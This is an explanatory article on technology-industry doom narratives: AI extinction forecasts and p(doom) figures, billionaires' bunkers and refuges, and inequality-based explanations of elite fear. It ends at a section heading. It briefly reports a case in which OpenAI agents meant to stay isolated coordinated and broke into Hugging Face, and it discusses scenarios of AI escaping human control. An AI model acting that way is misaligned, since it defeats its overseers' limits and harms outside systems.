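# Doom narratives in the technology industry: where they come from and how they shape the debate on AI risk

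## What is a doom narrative, and who in the technology industry tells one?

A doom narrative is a story, told as a forecast, in which present trends lead to the collapse of society or the end of humanity. People in the technology industry have long told such stories about their own work. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Jacob Coxon told a newer story of this kind in September 2026, when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post soon had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders was calling colleagues to a briefing on the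 dangers of AI.

The word "narrative" describes the form of such a claim and implies nothing about its truth, since a forecast of disaster can make a good story and still be correct.

### The vocabulary

The technology elite are the founders, executives, investors and leading researchers of large or influential technology companies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, clearly belongs to this group. Coxon barely fits the definition because he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who publicly endorsed Coxon's post, leads Anthropic's team for alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

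Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's institutions, order and supplies, which many people may survive. In 2017, on Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, the journalist Evan Osnos retold one technology executive's account of how it might start. The executive said that grocery stores depend on a supply chain that uses satellite positioning. Satellite positioning relies partly on the internet, which relies partly on the system that looks up internet addresses. A long failure in any of these could empty the shops.

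An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers a permanent AI takeover of the world, even if most people survived it, but not a collapse from which later generations recovered.

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, including science, engineering and strategy. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, exceeded humans only at chess. The journalist Jesse Singal says in *Will AI Kill You?* that the term has no precise definition, which leaves room for dispute about how close such a system is.

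A person's p(doom) is the probability they give that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger's is over 10% within the next decade. Axios has collected several others, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said 25% on stage and added that he hates the term (*There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly*, 2025).

| Who | Figure | Probability of what | By when, as reported |
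|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, formerly of Google | 10–20% | human extinction | no date |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | up to 20% | AI destroying the world | no date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | no date |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's 25% may include outcomes short of extinction, and Hubinger's "over 10%" has no upper limit, so the two figures don't show that Amodei is more pessimistic. "Doom" also covers several routes to disaster, including people using AI to make biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control. Axios notes that inside a laboratory a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger who heard the same figure about an aircraft would refuse to board. A p(doom) is a judgement,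 because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, and two people with the same number may have quite different reasons for it.

### Three stories under one name

In the oldest of the stories now circulating in Silicon Valley, society breaks down, with or without AI, and the rich must flee. Osnos heard it from entrepreneurs and investors. Steve Huffman, the chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, feared a temporary loss of government. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook employee, thought a society that loses its founding myth can descend into chaos. They and others cited the bitterness of the 2016 election, the failed response to Hurricane Katrina and the fragility of digital networks. The remedy is a private supply of food and weapons and a remote refuge. The writer Douglas Rushkoff heard the same story from five wealthy financiers, at least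 two of them billionaires, who wanted to know whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from the climate crisis (Rushkoff, in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*).

Another fear is that the poor or the unemployed will turn on the rich. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, calls it fear of "the pitchforks", meaning something like the Occupy protests but wider and more virulent. Osnos connected it with automation, which sets people who lose their jobs against the people responsible for the technology. The relevant evidence is employment, wages and the income gap, and the remedy is to change those conditions. Levchin, who opposes survivalism, asks worried acquaintances how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. He takes the income gap seriously but calls the other fears "artificial" in the passage of Osnos's *New Yorker* article that the web post *Doomsday Prep for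 the Super Rich* (2017) reproduces.

In another doom narrative, AI escapes control and kills or disempowers everyone. Its best-known tellers are the researchers Hinton, Hubinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI in this story needs no malice. Singal gives the standard illustration, in which a system with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole universe into paperclips, humans included, because nothing in its goal requires it to stop. The evidence combines arguments about future systems with observations of present ones. In July 2026 a swarm of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another worked out how to coordinate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The incident shows that agents can pursue a task past the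 limits their makers set, but the claim that such agents could kill everyone depends on further claims about what more capable systems could do. A remote refuge would be of little use against a catastrophe that spares nobody. The proposed remedies are alignment research, outside evaluators, slower development or, in Sanders's proposal, a ban on superintelligence.

The three are easily conflated because they can form one causal chain, in which AI takes the jobs, the jobless revolt, order fails and the rich leave. One person may also tell more than one of them. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* describes Amodei's essay of early 2026 as warning of existential danger, major job losses and concentrated wealth. Critics blend them as well. In July 2026 Huang dismissed both human extinction and the loss of half of American jobs as "complete nonsense", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the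 AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*. He argued that a worker's task is not the same thing as the worker's job, which may be a good point about employment but has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) supports treating the debates about extinction and jobs separately. The study used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and the premises behind each, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series popular in the industry. It then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. The two sides' conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% on jobs. In both debates, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and less about values. People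 arguing about extinction disagreed over whether designers can anticipate and control what they build, while those arguing about jobs disagreed over whether new work will replace the old, as it has after earlier inventions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts one doom narrative and rejects another. He signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On the podcast, he agreed that AI will eliminate jobs but argued that the transition would make society richer and was no cause for concern. The investor Ray Dalio, by contrast, argued that job losses from automation are an emergency that needs a serious plan.

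### What people believe, say and pay for

Researchers can study how much the technology elite fear doom by asking what they believe in private, recording what they say in public, or tracing what they spend money on, but beliefs, statements and spending are weak evidence for one another.

Public statements about AI risk do not reliably show what the speaker believes. Coxon claims that executives soften their phrasing in the press and express fear privately, and his former colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports that critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Public statements understate private fear if Coxon is right, and overstate it if the critics are. Statements also change with the date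 and the audience. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, records that Altman urged senators in 2023 to introduce federal licensing and told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind about the danger, about the remedy, or only about what was prudent to say.

How much a person's spending on preparations reveals about their beliefs depends on how rich they are. Justin Kan, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, compared his friends' preparations to insurance when he spoke to Osnos, in a passage excerpted in *A Remote Event, but One with a Very Severe Downside* (2017). Suppose a person with $1 billion would give up the whole fortune to survive a collapse, and can buy a refuge for $3 million. If the refuge works, it is worth buying whenever the probability of collapse exceeds 0.3% ($3 million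 divided by $1 billion). So a person might buy one while believing that society will almost certainly hold together. The purchase may not reflect even that much fear. *Survivalism among the super-rich, the 1% of the 1%* (2017) quotes Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some hideaway but likened the decision to buying a vacation home. Conversely, someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to buy a refuge.

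The same difficulty affects the common retort that nobody who believed the warnings would go on building AI. In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon says that researchers see the hazards and continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. A frightened researcher who feels caught in a race would keep working on AI, and so would an unworried one with a good salary, so staying in the job is weak evidence of what either believes.

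Acts against a person's own interests are more informative. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it unlikely that he spoke to raise their value. He still owns equity in OpenAI, though, so his departure doesn't rule out a financial motive. Even if it did, it would only show that he believed what he said.

### The range of opinion

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board and safety committee in September 2026, stands near one end. He wrote that month that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could die. This forecast is conditional, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he now sees a meaningful risk in the very near term, after long believing that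 AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe.

Huang, at the other end, called the claim that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in July 2026, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). In September he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. That figure and Hubinger's 10% cover different periods, so strictly both could be right, although people often contrast them. The July remark isn't limited to any period and does contradict Hubinger. Huang's position is also narrower than these remarks suggest. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang calls concern about AI safety legitimate and wants companies to devote engineers to it, but objects to frightening the public and to rushing into new laws.

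Most prominent figures fall somewhere in between. Amodei, who puts the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%, called in September 2026 for slower development of the most advanced models. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, while Amazon declined to endorse an industry-wide slowdown, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but remained optimistic because he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew.

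Koçak and colleagues' comparison of two computer scientists shows most clearly what divides the two ends. Yann LeCun holds that AI will improve gradually, that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive lead, and that defensive AI will block hostile AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that extinction allows no second attempt. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether failures along the way will be recoverable. Across the podcast, 106 conclusions on existential risk were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Podcast guests are not a random sample of the industry, and some do not work in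 it, but the near-even split makes it hard to present either view as fringe among those who speak publicly.

### Four families of explanation

Writers have given four main explanations for why these stories flourish in the technology industry, which is a separate question from whether the stories are true.

One explanation for people's fear of AI is that they have seen evidence of danger or reasoned their way to it. The Axios reporters take this explanation seriously because insiders work with models the public has not yet seen, and dozens of these insiders had sounded increasingly worried over months of conversation.

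Another explanation is inequality and politics. The wealthy survivalists whom Osnos met sensed that the gap between rich and poor was dangerous. On this account, they are expressing anxiety about the society that made them rich when they forecast its collapse.

The third is religious inheritance. Millenarianism, the belief that the present order will soon be destroyed and replaced by a transformed world, is far older than computing, and modern forecasts may borrow its form, in part through fiction. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect in 2026, traces the AI story through Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, whose factory-made workers wipe out humanity. He observes that Shelley and Čapek both treated the soul as the difference between humans and their creations.

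The last is commercial interest. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and that creating a problem is a fine way to create demand. Reassurance is open to the same suspicion, since Nvidia sells the chips that the AI boom runs on, and Singal thinks Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic.

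All four explanations can be partly true, even of one person. A researcher may fear AI because of what a model did in last week's test and also hold shares that rise when investors believe the technology is powerful. The only conflict between the explanations is over how much each contributes, which may well differ between an investor with a refuge in New Zealand and an alignment researcher who has never considered buying one.

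## How far do technology leaders prepare for collapse, and what do they say they fear?

Some technology leaders prepare for a breakdown of society and have told reporters so under their own names. It is much harder to establish how many prepare, and how seriously. A few people have described their own supplies, and New Zealand officials have published their files on one investor. Many other stories come from anonymous sources or guesswork, but the press often reports them in the same tone as the better-sourced ones.

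### What they have said about themselves

Steve Huffman of Reddit had eye surgery because he thinks people who need glasses or contact lenses would be likely victims if civilisation collapsed. He told Osnos, who described the conversation on Fresh Air, that he also keeps food, guns, ammunition and a couple of motorcycles for leaving town quickly. Antonio García Martínez bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 election campaign and brought in generators, solar panels and, as he put it, thousands of rounds of ammunition. Both men were talking about their own property, so there is little reason to doubt the facts. Their preparations are fairly modest. Huffman thought he could protect himself "for a while", and neither man has a bunker among the preparations Osnos describes.

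Sam Altman gave the most quoted list. In a 2016 interview with *The New Yorker* he mentioned guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli army and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. He also had a big piece of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, to which he could fly. According to the Swiss news site Bluewin's *Wie sich die Tech-Milliardäre auf den Weltuntergang vorbereiten*, he feared a virus modified in a laboratory, an AI that attacks people, and nuclear powers fighting over scarce resources. He added that none of his supplies would help if AGI went wrong, but that they made a nice hobby. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

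Some later retellings leave that qualification out. *Ötcsillagos apokalipszis* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet, reproduces a social-media post that quotes the list but inserts "with AI" in brackets, which makes Altman seem to have stocked up in case AI goes badly wrong. He had said almost the opposite. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that Altman has also said he has well-reinforced concrete basements. He named armed conflict as the recent reason for thinking about the matter more seriously.

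### Peter Thiel's passport and his lodge

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, is the investor journalists most often connect with a refuge in New Zealand. Much of the story that he would flee there seems to come from Altman. Magyar Nemzet reports that Altman said his own fallback was Thiel's property. *Bunker Mentality*, from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, reports that Thiel told Altman he planned to escape there by private jet after a natural disaster or political breakdown.

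The official files are more reliable, but they cover only Peter Thiel's New Zealand citizenship. According to the Department of Internal Affairs' *New Zealand Citizenship of Mr Peter Thiel* (2017), Thiel applied in January 2011, and the minister approved his application that June under a clause that allows for exceptional circumstances and for a benefit to the country. Thiel then attended a private citizenship ceremony at the New Zealand consulate in Santa Monica, California. From 2012 to 2016, ministers approved only 92 people under that clause, while the department received about 30,000 citizenship applications of all kinds each year.

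The department at first refused to disclose how long Thiel had spent in New Zealand, but the Ombudsman ruled that the public interest outweighed his privacy (*Request for the number of days Peter Thiel spent in New Zealand*). RNZ's *Who is Peter Thiel?* (2017) reported that he had spent 12 days there when he applied for citizenship. A permanent resident would normally have to spend more than 70% of five years there.

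The files show that Thiel received an unusual favour, but not why he wanted it. In his application, he wrote that no other country aligned more with his view of the future, and he praised New Zealand as stable and free of corruption, according to Fortune (2017). Stability would appeal to someone who expected trouble elsewhere, but applicants for citizenship also tend to praise the country.

RTÉ calls the building Thiel planned near Lake Wānaka "bunker-like", and Bluewin calls it a luxury bunker. But the Otago Daily Times' court report, *Lodge’s fate sealed as Thiel appeal fails*, describes a luxury lodge of four grass-roofed buildings for up to 30 guests. Local commissioners refused permission in 2022, and the Environment Court rejected an appeal by Thiel's company, Second Star, in 2024. Both ruled against the lodge because of its effect on the view. The district plan requires buildings in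 that protected landscape to be "reasonably difficult to see", and the lodge would have had a line of glass nearly as long as two football fields, parts of it visible from a public trail.

The dispute was about landscape, so the court's refusal is not evidence that Thiel was preparing for collapse. The long glass front would also be an odd choice for a hideout. But an earlier Otago Daily Times report notes that the plans included a basement of 1,165 square metres, and a remote lodge with a basement that large could serve as a refuge as well as a place to entertain.

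Peter Thiel now seems less attached to New Zealand. According to The Spinoff's *God no longer defend Peter Thiel, please*, he has wound down his business interests there and has little left but the passport. In 2026 he bought a $12 million house in Buenos Aires. Mint's *Peter Thiel bought a $12 million Buenos Aires mansion* cites a *New York Times* report in which two anonymous people familiar with his thinking call Argentina a possible fallback.

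The reported motives include a proposed 5% tax on the assets of California's billionaires, Thiel's liking for President Javier Milei's politics, and distance from the conflicts of the northern hemisphere. Thiel has also warned in public about nuclear war and unregulated AI. Someone might buy a house abroad to avoid tax or to escape a world war, so a purchase alone doesn't establish the motive.

Exame's *Peter Thiel compra mansão de US$ 12 milhões na Buenos Aires* (2026), again citing the *New York Times*, says Thiel plans to build a bunker in Uruguay in case of a nuclear crisis. This is the most direct evidence that he is preparing for collapse, but also the weakest. Mint's version attributes even the purchase of the land to one unnamed person. Thiel's own recorded remarks are less dramatic. According to the New Zealand Herald, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could not decide whether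 to leave California or the United States, but that much of the world was "doing so much worse".

His friend Martin Varsavsky, a technology entrepreneur, is much more open about it. He said "It's good to have a Plan B for civilization" and describes the ranch he has built in the Argentine province of Mendoza as a possible shelter in a third world war.

### Zuckerberg's shelter, and what other people report

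Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, owns about 1,400 acres on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, where the land and construction have cost an estimated $270 million. *Wired* magazine revealed that the estate includes an underground shelter. According to RTÉ, the shelter covers 5,000 square feet and seems to have a blast-resistant door, an escape hatch and its own supplies of energy and food. Zuckerberg denies that it is for doomsday and calls it a little shelter, like a basement.

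Calling it a basement understates it, because it has blast doors. Anonymous workers told *Wired* that they thought Zuckerberg was building a post-apocalyptic bunker or even "a vast underground city", according to Fortune (2024). But managers had forbidden workers from different crews to talk to one another, so any one of them was poorly placed to know what the whole project was for. The shelter could also serve more ordinary purposes, since the very rich are targets for kidnappers, as RTÉ points out, and Hawaii has hurricanes. Its size and separate food supply suggest that Zuckerberg had a longer emergency in mind than a burglary, but no public evidence shows which one.

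There are only rumours about the preparations of some other famous technology leaders. *Fortune* repeats a *New York Post* story that Bill Gates has underground areas beneath all his homes and that Elon Musk has something similar. RTÉ found no specific details of any Musk bunker but presumed that he would have access to one.

"We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told his team in 2023, according to people present. The journalist Karen Hao reports this in her book *Empire of AI*, which Fortune (2025) summarises. Sutskever thought governments around the world would want AGI so badly that its makers would need protection from them, and a bunker might be of some use for that. He added that going in would be optional, which makes it hard to tell how seriously he meant the plan.

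Rushkoff's anecdote has done the most to shape the public image of the frightened billionaire. In 2017 he travelled to a desert resort to give a talk but instead sat at a table with the five financiers who wanted to compare New Zealand with Alaska. They also asked how long to plan to survive without help and whether a shelter needs its own air supply. The head of a brokerage house said that he had almost finished an underground bunker and asked how he could keep authority over his guards after "the event", the group's term for whatever causes the collapse. One man had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on a signal. The five considered locking up the food with combinations that only they knew, making the guards wear "disciplinary collars of some kind", or replacing the guards with robots.

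Rushkoff is the only source for the meeting. He has not named the men, and he is a self-described Marxist who regards them as a symptom of what is wrong with the digital economy. Nobody can check his account, though that doesn't mean he made it up. Five investors at one resort are also a tiny, self-selected sample. Some retellings add to the story. Magyar Nemzet describes the whole group as billionaires, whereas Rushkoff counted at least two, and RTÉ calls the collars shock collars. Rushkoff came to doubt that the men wanted practical advice, since they could have hired a security expert for that. He thinks they wanted a justification for leaving everyone else behind.

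### Do more than half of them have "apocalypse insurance"?

The best-known statistic about these preparations is still Reid Hoffman's 2017 guess that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have a hideaway, or "apocalypse insurance". Exame reports that he meant anything from an elaborate bunker to a discreet property in another country, and that he described mentioning a house purchase in New Zealand as a kind of wink. He also compared the hideaways to holiday homes. This definition is so broad that it might include a billionaire who bought a house abroad for the skiing, and at least half of billionaires probably own a second home somewhere remote.

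Bluewin reports Hoffman's guess as up to half, although he gave half as a minimum. Neither Bluewin nor Exame cites a survey or count to support the figure, although both were writing in 2026, nine years after he offered it. Anyone doing a proper count would have to decide whether holiday homes qualify and then trace properties that rich people often hold through companies, as Thiel did at Wānaka. Without such a count, Hoffman's figure is an insider's impression of his own circle. It may be accurate, but it cannot show whether prepping has become more common since 2017.

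Reports from 2026 add few new cases. According to UA.News' *Tech Billionaires Are Shaping a New World Order*, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story on 27 November, "Artificial Intelligence Dictators", about the growing political power of Musk, Zuckerberg, Thiel and Altman. Judging by summaries in other outlets, the story's passages on preparation mostly repeat known cases. They cover the Kauai shelter, Thiel's foreign properties and Altman's list, which was by then ten years old.

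Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång*, a Swedish summary, sets these preparations beside California Forever, a city that the investor Marc Andreessen is planning. The city is meant for 400,000 people, which is too many for a hideaway. The Russian tabloid Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* reports that AI companies are modelling a cyberattack that would paralyse banks, the internet, power stations and water supplies at once. This detail would be new, but Life.ru is a weak source, and any large technology company might reasonably run such an exercise.

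The main new facts of the year are Thiel's house in Buenos Aires and Varsavsky's explanation of his ranch. The number of articles on the subject has grown much faster than the number of known refuges.

### What a refuge costs a billionaire

A refuge can cost a very rich owner only a small share of their wealth. Osnos spent a night in the Survival Condo Project, luxury flats in a former nuclear missile silo in Kansas, where a whole flat cost about $3 million. That is 0.3% of a $1 billion fortune. For a household with $200,000, the same share is $600. Spending that much on a small generator and some tinned food would not show that a family expected society to fall apart.

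Thiel's house in Buenos Aires cost $12 million, or about 0.04% of a fortune that Exame puts at $28 billion. The same share of the household's wealth would be $86.

These comparisons probably still overstate the sacrifice. A family with $200,000 has most of it in a home or a pension and would notice spending $600, while spending $3 million doesn't change a billionaire's daily life. A house also keeps much of its value and is pleasant to stay in.

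The earlier threshold of a 0.3% chance of collapse, however, assumed that the refuge would work. If it would save its owner in only one collapse out of ten, the threshold rises to 3%. Rushkoff gives reasons to expect a high failure rate. A sealed underground garden can become contaminated, with no fresh soil to replace what is lost. Small islands need deliveries of basic goods by air or sea, and solar panels and water filters need servicing and replacement. To justify the purchase, a buyer who took these problems seriously would need to think collapse more likely or have another use for the place.

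Preparations are better evidence of real concern when they have drawbacks that wealth doesn't reduce. Huffman's eye surgery carried the same small medical risk for him as for anyone else, so it is stronger evidence than a much more expensive house would be. It still isn't proof, because plenty of people have their eyes corrected for convenience.

### The bunker trade and everyone else's preparations

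Bunker sellers give figures that seem more concrete. Larry Hall, who developed the Kansas silo, told Osnos that he had sold every unit except his own. Vesti.bg's "Оцеляването на най-богатите" reports that Ron Hubbard, the owner of Atlas Survival Shelters in Texas, said inquiries had risen tenfold since the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran. Exame cites a consultancy's claim that manufacturers have seen demand jump by as much as 1,000% during conflicts.

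These are marketing claims and should carry little weight. A tenfold increase in inquiries could be a rise from five to fifty, and inquiries don't always lead to sales. Sellers also gain when customers believe that others are buying. Some of the most striking projects are only plans, such as the Aerie, a $300 million underground club for 625 members that the American company SAFE announced for 2026.

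Rushkoff's experience suggests that preparations for collapse are harder to sell to billionaires than the brochures imply. After he published his story, several firms that sell them asked him to introduce them to the five men. One correspondent, J. C. Cole, was offering investors a place on a fortified farm and a stake in a network of local farms for $3 million. By 2022, no one had accepted.

Total shelter sales also provide little evidence about the technology industry. Rising S, a Texan firm, sells shelters for $40,000 to $8.3 million and has three crucifixes in its logo. Rushkoff thinks its products suit evangelical Christians better than technology billionaires. He describes most of the investors in luxury bunker communities as "aspiring billionaires".

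Ordinary people prepare too. According to RTÉ, a study by FEMA, the American disaster agency, estimated that 20 million Americans class themselves as preppers, which would be about one adult in thirteen. The figure covers people who have made specific preparations for a disaster, which may be sensible in a country with hurricanes and wildfires. It can't be compared with Hoffman's figure of half, because he was counting houses abroad.

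Switzerland has required shelters since 1963 and has over 360,000 of them, in principle enough for the whole population, according to Bluewin. The Swiss have them because of a Cold War building rule, not because they are unusually afraid of an apocalypse, so a shelter alone is weak evidence for the fears that some reporters attribute to Zuckerberg.

### What they say they are afraid of

The fears that technology leaders and investors have voiced are varied, and most have nothing to do with a superintelligence.

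| Feared event | Who has named it | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Osnos's interviewees, Altman, Rushkoff's five investors | a wider Ebola outbreak, or a virus modified in a laboratory |
| Earthquake | Osnos's interviewees | a rupture of the San Andreas fault at San Francisco |
| Failure of linked digital systems | an unnamed chief executive, the five investors | empty shops, or a hack that takes everything down |
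| Loss of government | Huffman, García Martínez | institutions that stop working or that nobody trusts |
| Civil unrest | Levchin (describing his peers), the five investors | crowds turning on the rich |
| War | Altman, Varsavsky | nuclear powers fighting, or an attack on Taiwan or Lithuania |
| AI | Osnos's interviewees, Altman, Sutskever | lost jobs, an AI that attacks people, or governments competing for AGI |

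Osnos found that his interviewees cared less about the initial event than about its aftermath, when shops, police and courts might stop working. Most imagined a gradual loss of order, which some connected with the gap between rich and poor, until one day they no longer felt safe in their city homes and left for the compound. Terry Gross, the host of Fresh Air, asked how anyone would fly a private plane to the refuge without satellite navigation. Because they imagined a slow decline, they expected to leave before satellite navigation failed.

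The table shows three different concerns about AI. The people Osnos met in 2017 associated it with automation and lost jobs, while Sutskever worried about governments. Only Altman mentioned an AI that attacks people, and he said his supplies would be useless if AGI went wrong. No one in these cases says he bought a refuge to survive an AI that had escaped control, so they don't support Bluewin's conclusion that these men fear their own invention most. The bunkers are therefore poor evidence about whether their owners expect AI to cause human extinction.

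Not everyone in the industry finds the breakdown of society plausible. Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* made him a hero to Steve Jobs, told Osnos that he had tried survivalism in the 1970s and found it a strange way to live. Since then, he said, examples of resilience had impressed him more than examples of frailty. He thought society would more likely carry on and face the harder task of looking after its neediest members.

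The fear of losing the government depends partly on who is governing. Osnos was surprised to find survivalists on the left as well as the right. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, a friend at a hedge fund told Justin Kan that a home overseas would be worth a great deal if Trump turned out to be a fascist dictator. In November 2026 Hubbard, a conservative, was asked why his bunker sales had jumped after the midterm elections. He answered that "we feel like we lost our country".

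## Why do some writers trace these fears to inequality and political anxiety?

Most of the technology leaders who have described their preparations for collapse worry less about the disaster itself than about how other people would behave afterwards. Several writers have therefore looked for the source of this fear in inequality and social division, but they disagree about how these would produce it. The rich may fear a revolt, or may find it easier to escape social problems than to fix them. They may imagine machines that behave as their own businesses do, or their wealth may let them take risks whose harms fall on others.

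### Fear of revolt

In January 2015, Robert Johnson, the president of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, told an audience in Davos that he knew hedge-fund managers all over the world who were buying airstrips and farms in places like New Zealand because they wanted a getaway. He said his acquaintances had even worked out that the pilot's family would need seats on the plane. Johnson blamed the income gap for their fear. He told the journalist Evan Osnos that twenty-five hedge-fund managers earned more than all the kindergarten teachers in America combined, and that being one of those twenty-five "doesn't feel good".

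Levchin's "pitchforks" are the technology industry's version of the same idea. In this story, automation takes people's jobs, those people blame the owners of the machines, their anger grows into disorder that the state cannot contain, and the rich see this coming and prepare. If Johnson and Levchin are right about what frightens the rich, the rich must believe every step of the story, but it need not be true, so employment figures can't settle whether the two men are right. Evidence that people who prepare are thinking about something else would count against their explanation.

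Some of these fears have little to do with inequality, since an earthquake or a pandemic would threaten San Francisco however evenly its residents shared their income. But a slow loss of order worried Osnos's interviewees more, and some of them connected it with the income gap. Osnos told Fresh Air that they had also begun to doubt that Americans would go on respecting contracts, courts and reliable information, which their fortunes depend on. A country could lose its trust in courts without becoming more unequal, so at least part of the fear is political.

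Levchin's acquaintances are afraid of the poor, but by 2026 some younger people in the industry had a different fear about money. Il Post's *La Silicon Valley vuole accumulare soldi finché si può* (2026) describes a belief that AI will automate so much work that nobody will be able to get rich later. Sheridan Clayborne, who works at an AI start-up and is afraid of becoming poor, said that people must make money now or join the "permanent underclass".

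The two fears also call for opposite preparations. Someone who expects a permanent underclass should accumulate money, but Rushkoff's five financiers expected theirs to be worthless after the collapse. Elon Musk seems to hold a bit of both views. Il Post reports that he predicts unrest and mass unemployment, followed by an age of abundance in which money has no purpose. It also reports that he has meanwhile pressed Tesla for a trillion-dollar pay package.

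Some evidence also suggests that AI companies expect public anger, but over a disaster rather than a slow loss of jobs. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI*, relaying Axios, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for a backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack on banks, the internet or power supplies. Many insiders expect one within six to twelve months, though OpenAI said it does not treat such scenarios as inevitable. The companies are preparing by educating Congress. This looks like ordinary corporate planning, and it is weak evidence that executives are frightened of a mob.

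### Escape instead of repair

Terry Gross asked Osnos, in effect, why rich people who fear the effects of inequality don't spend their money on reducing it. Levchin asks his acquaintances the same thing. Johnson's answer was that the wealthy lack a "spirit of stewardship". He thought that more money for schools, parks, the arts and health care would "take an awful lot of sting out of society".

Rushkoff thinks that people in the technology business learn to leave behind the harm they cause, an attitude he calls "the Mindset". In his account, a founder builds a company that harms other people, such as the children who mine its metals or the customers whose printers stop working after a set number of pages, then sells it and leaves. After enough success, he comes to believe that money and technology can protect him from the damage they do. In WBUR's *In 'Survival of the Richest,' author Douglas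 Rushkoff examines the escape plans*, Rushkoff compares this to building "a car that can go fast enough to escape from its own exhaust". When the damage grows large enough to threaten society, the founder looks for a way out of society too.

Some of the industry's favourite books encourage the hope of escape. A review of Rushkoff's book in The Conversation describes how *The Sovereign Individual* has influenced start-up founders. It predicts the rise of a "cognitive elite" powerful enough to govern everyone else or simply disregard them, and Peter Thiel wrote the foreword to its 2020 reprint. But a person who wants independence from governments isn't necessarily afraid that governments will fall. Another article in The Conversation argues that billionaires who buy vast remote estates are trying to set up medieval-style fiefdoms, even though they look like preppers. If so, the estates reflect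 a desire for power, and Rushkoff would be wrong to treat them as a sign of dread.

Rushkoff's argument is hard to disprove. He includes among the "tech bro responses to the coming apocalypse" both the man who flees to an island and the man who goes to Davos with a software plan to save the planet. If fleeing and trying to help are both symptoms, almost anything a billionaire does will fit his argument. A fairer test would be whether people with refuges do less to repair society than equally rich people without them, which can't be determined from five men at a resort.

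A billionaire might also choose escape because one person's money can do little to reduce the country's inequality. A flat in the Kansas silo costs about $3 million. A 5% tax on a $1 billion fortune would raise $50 million, or about 15 cents for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Paying that voluntarily would make the billionaire no safer, whereas the flat might protect him. Redistribution could reduce the danger only if many rich people paid, so a billionaire might sincerely want higher taxes on everyone in his position and still buy the flat.

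### What founders want from government

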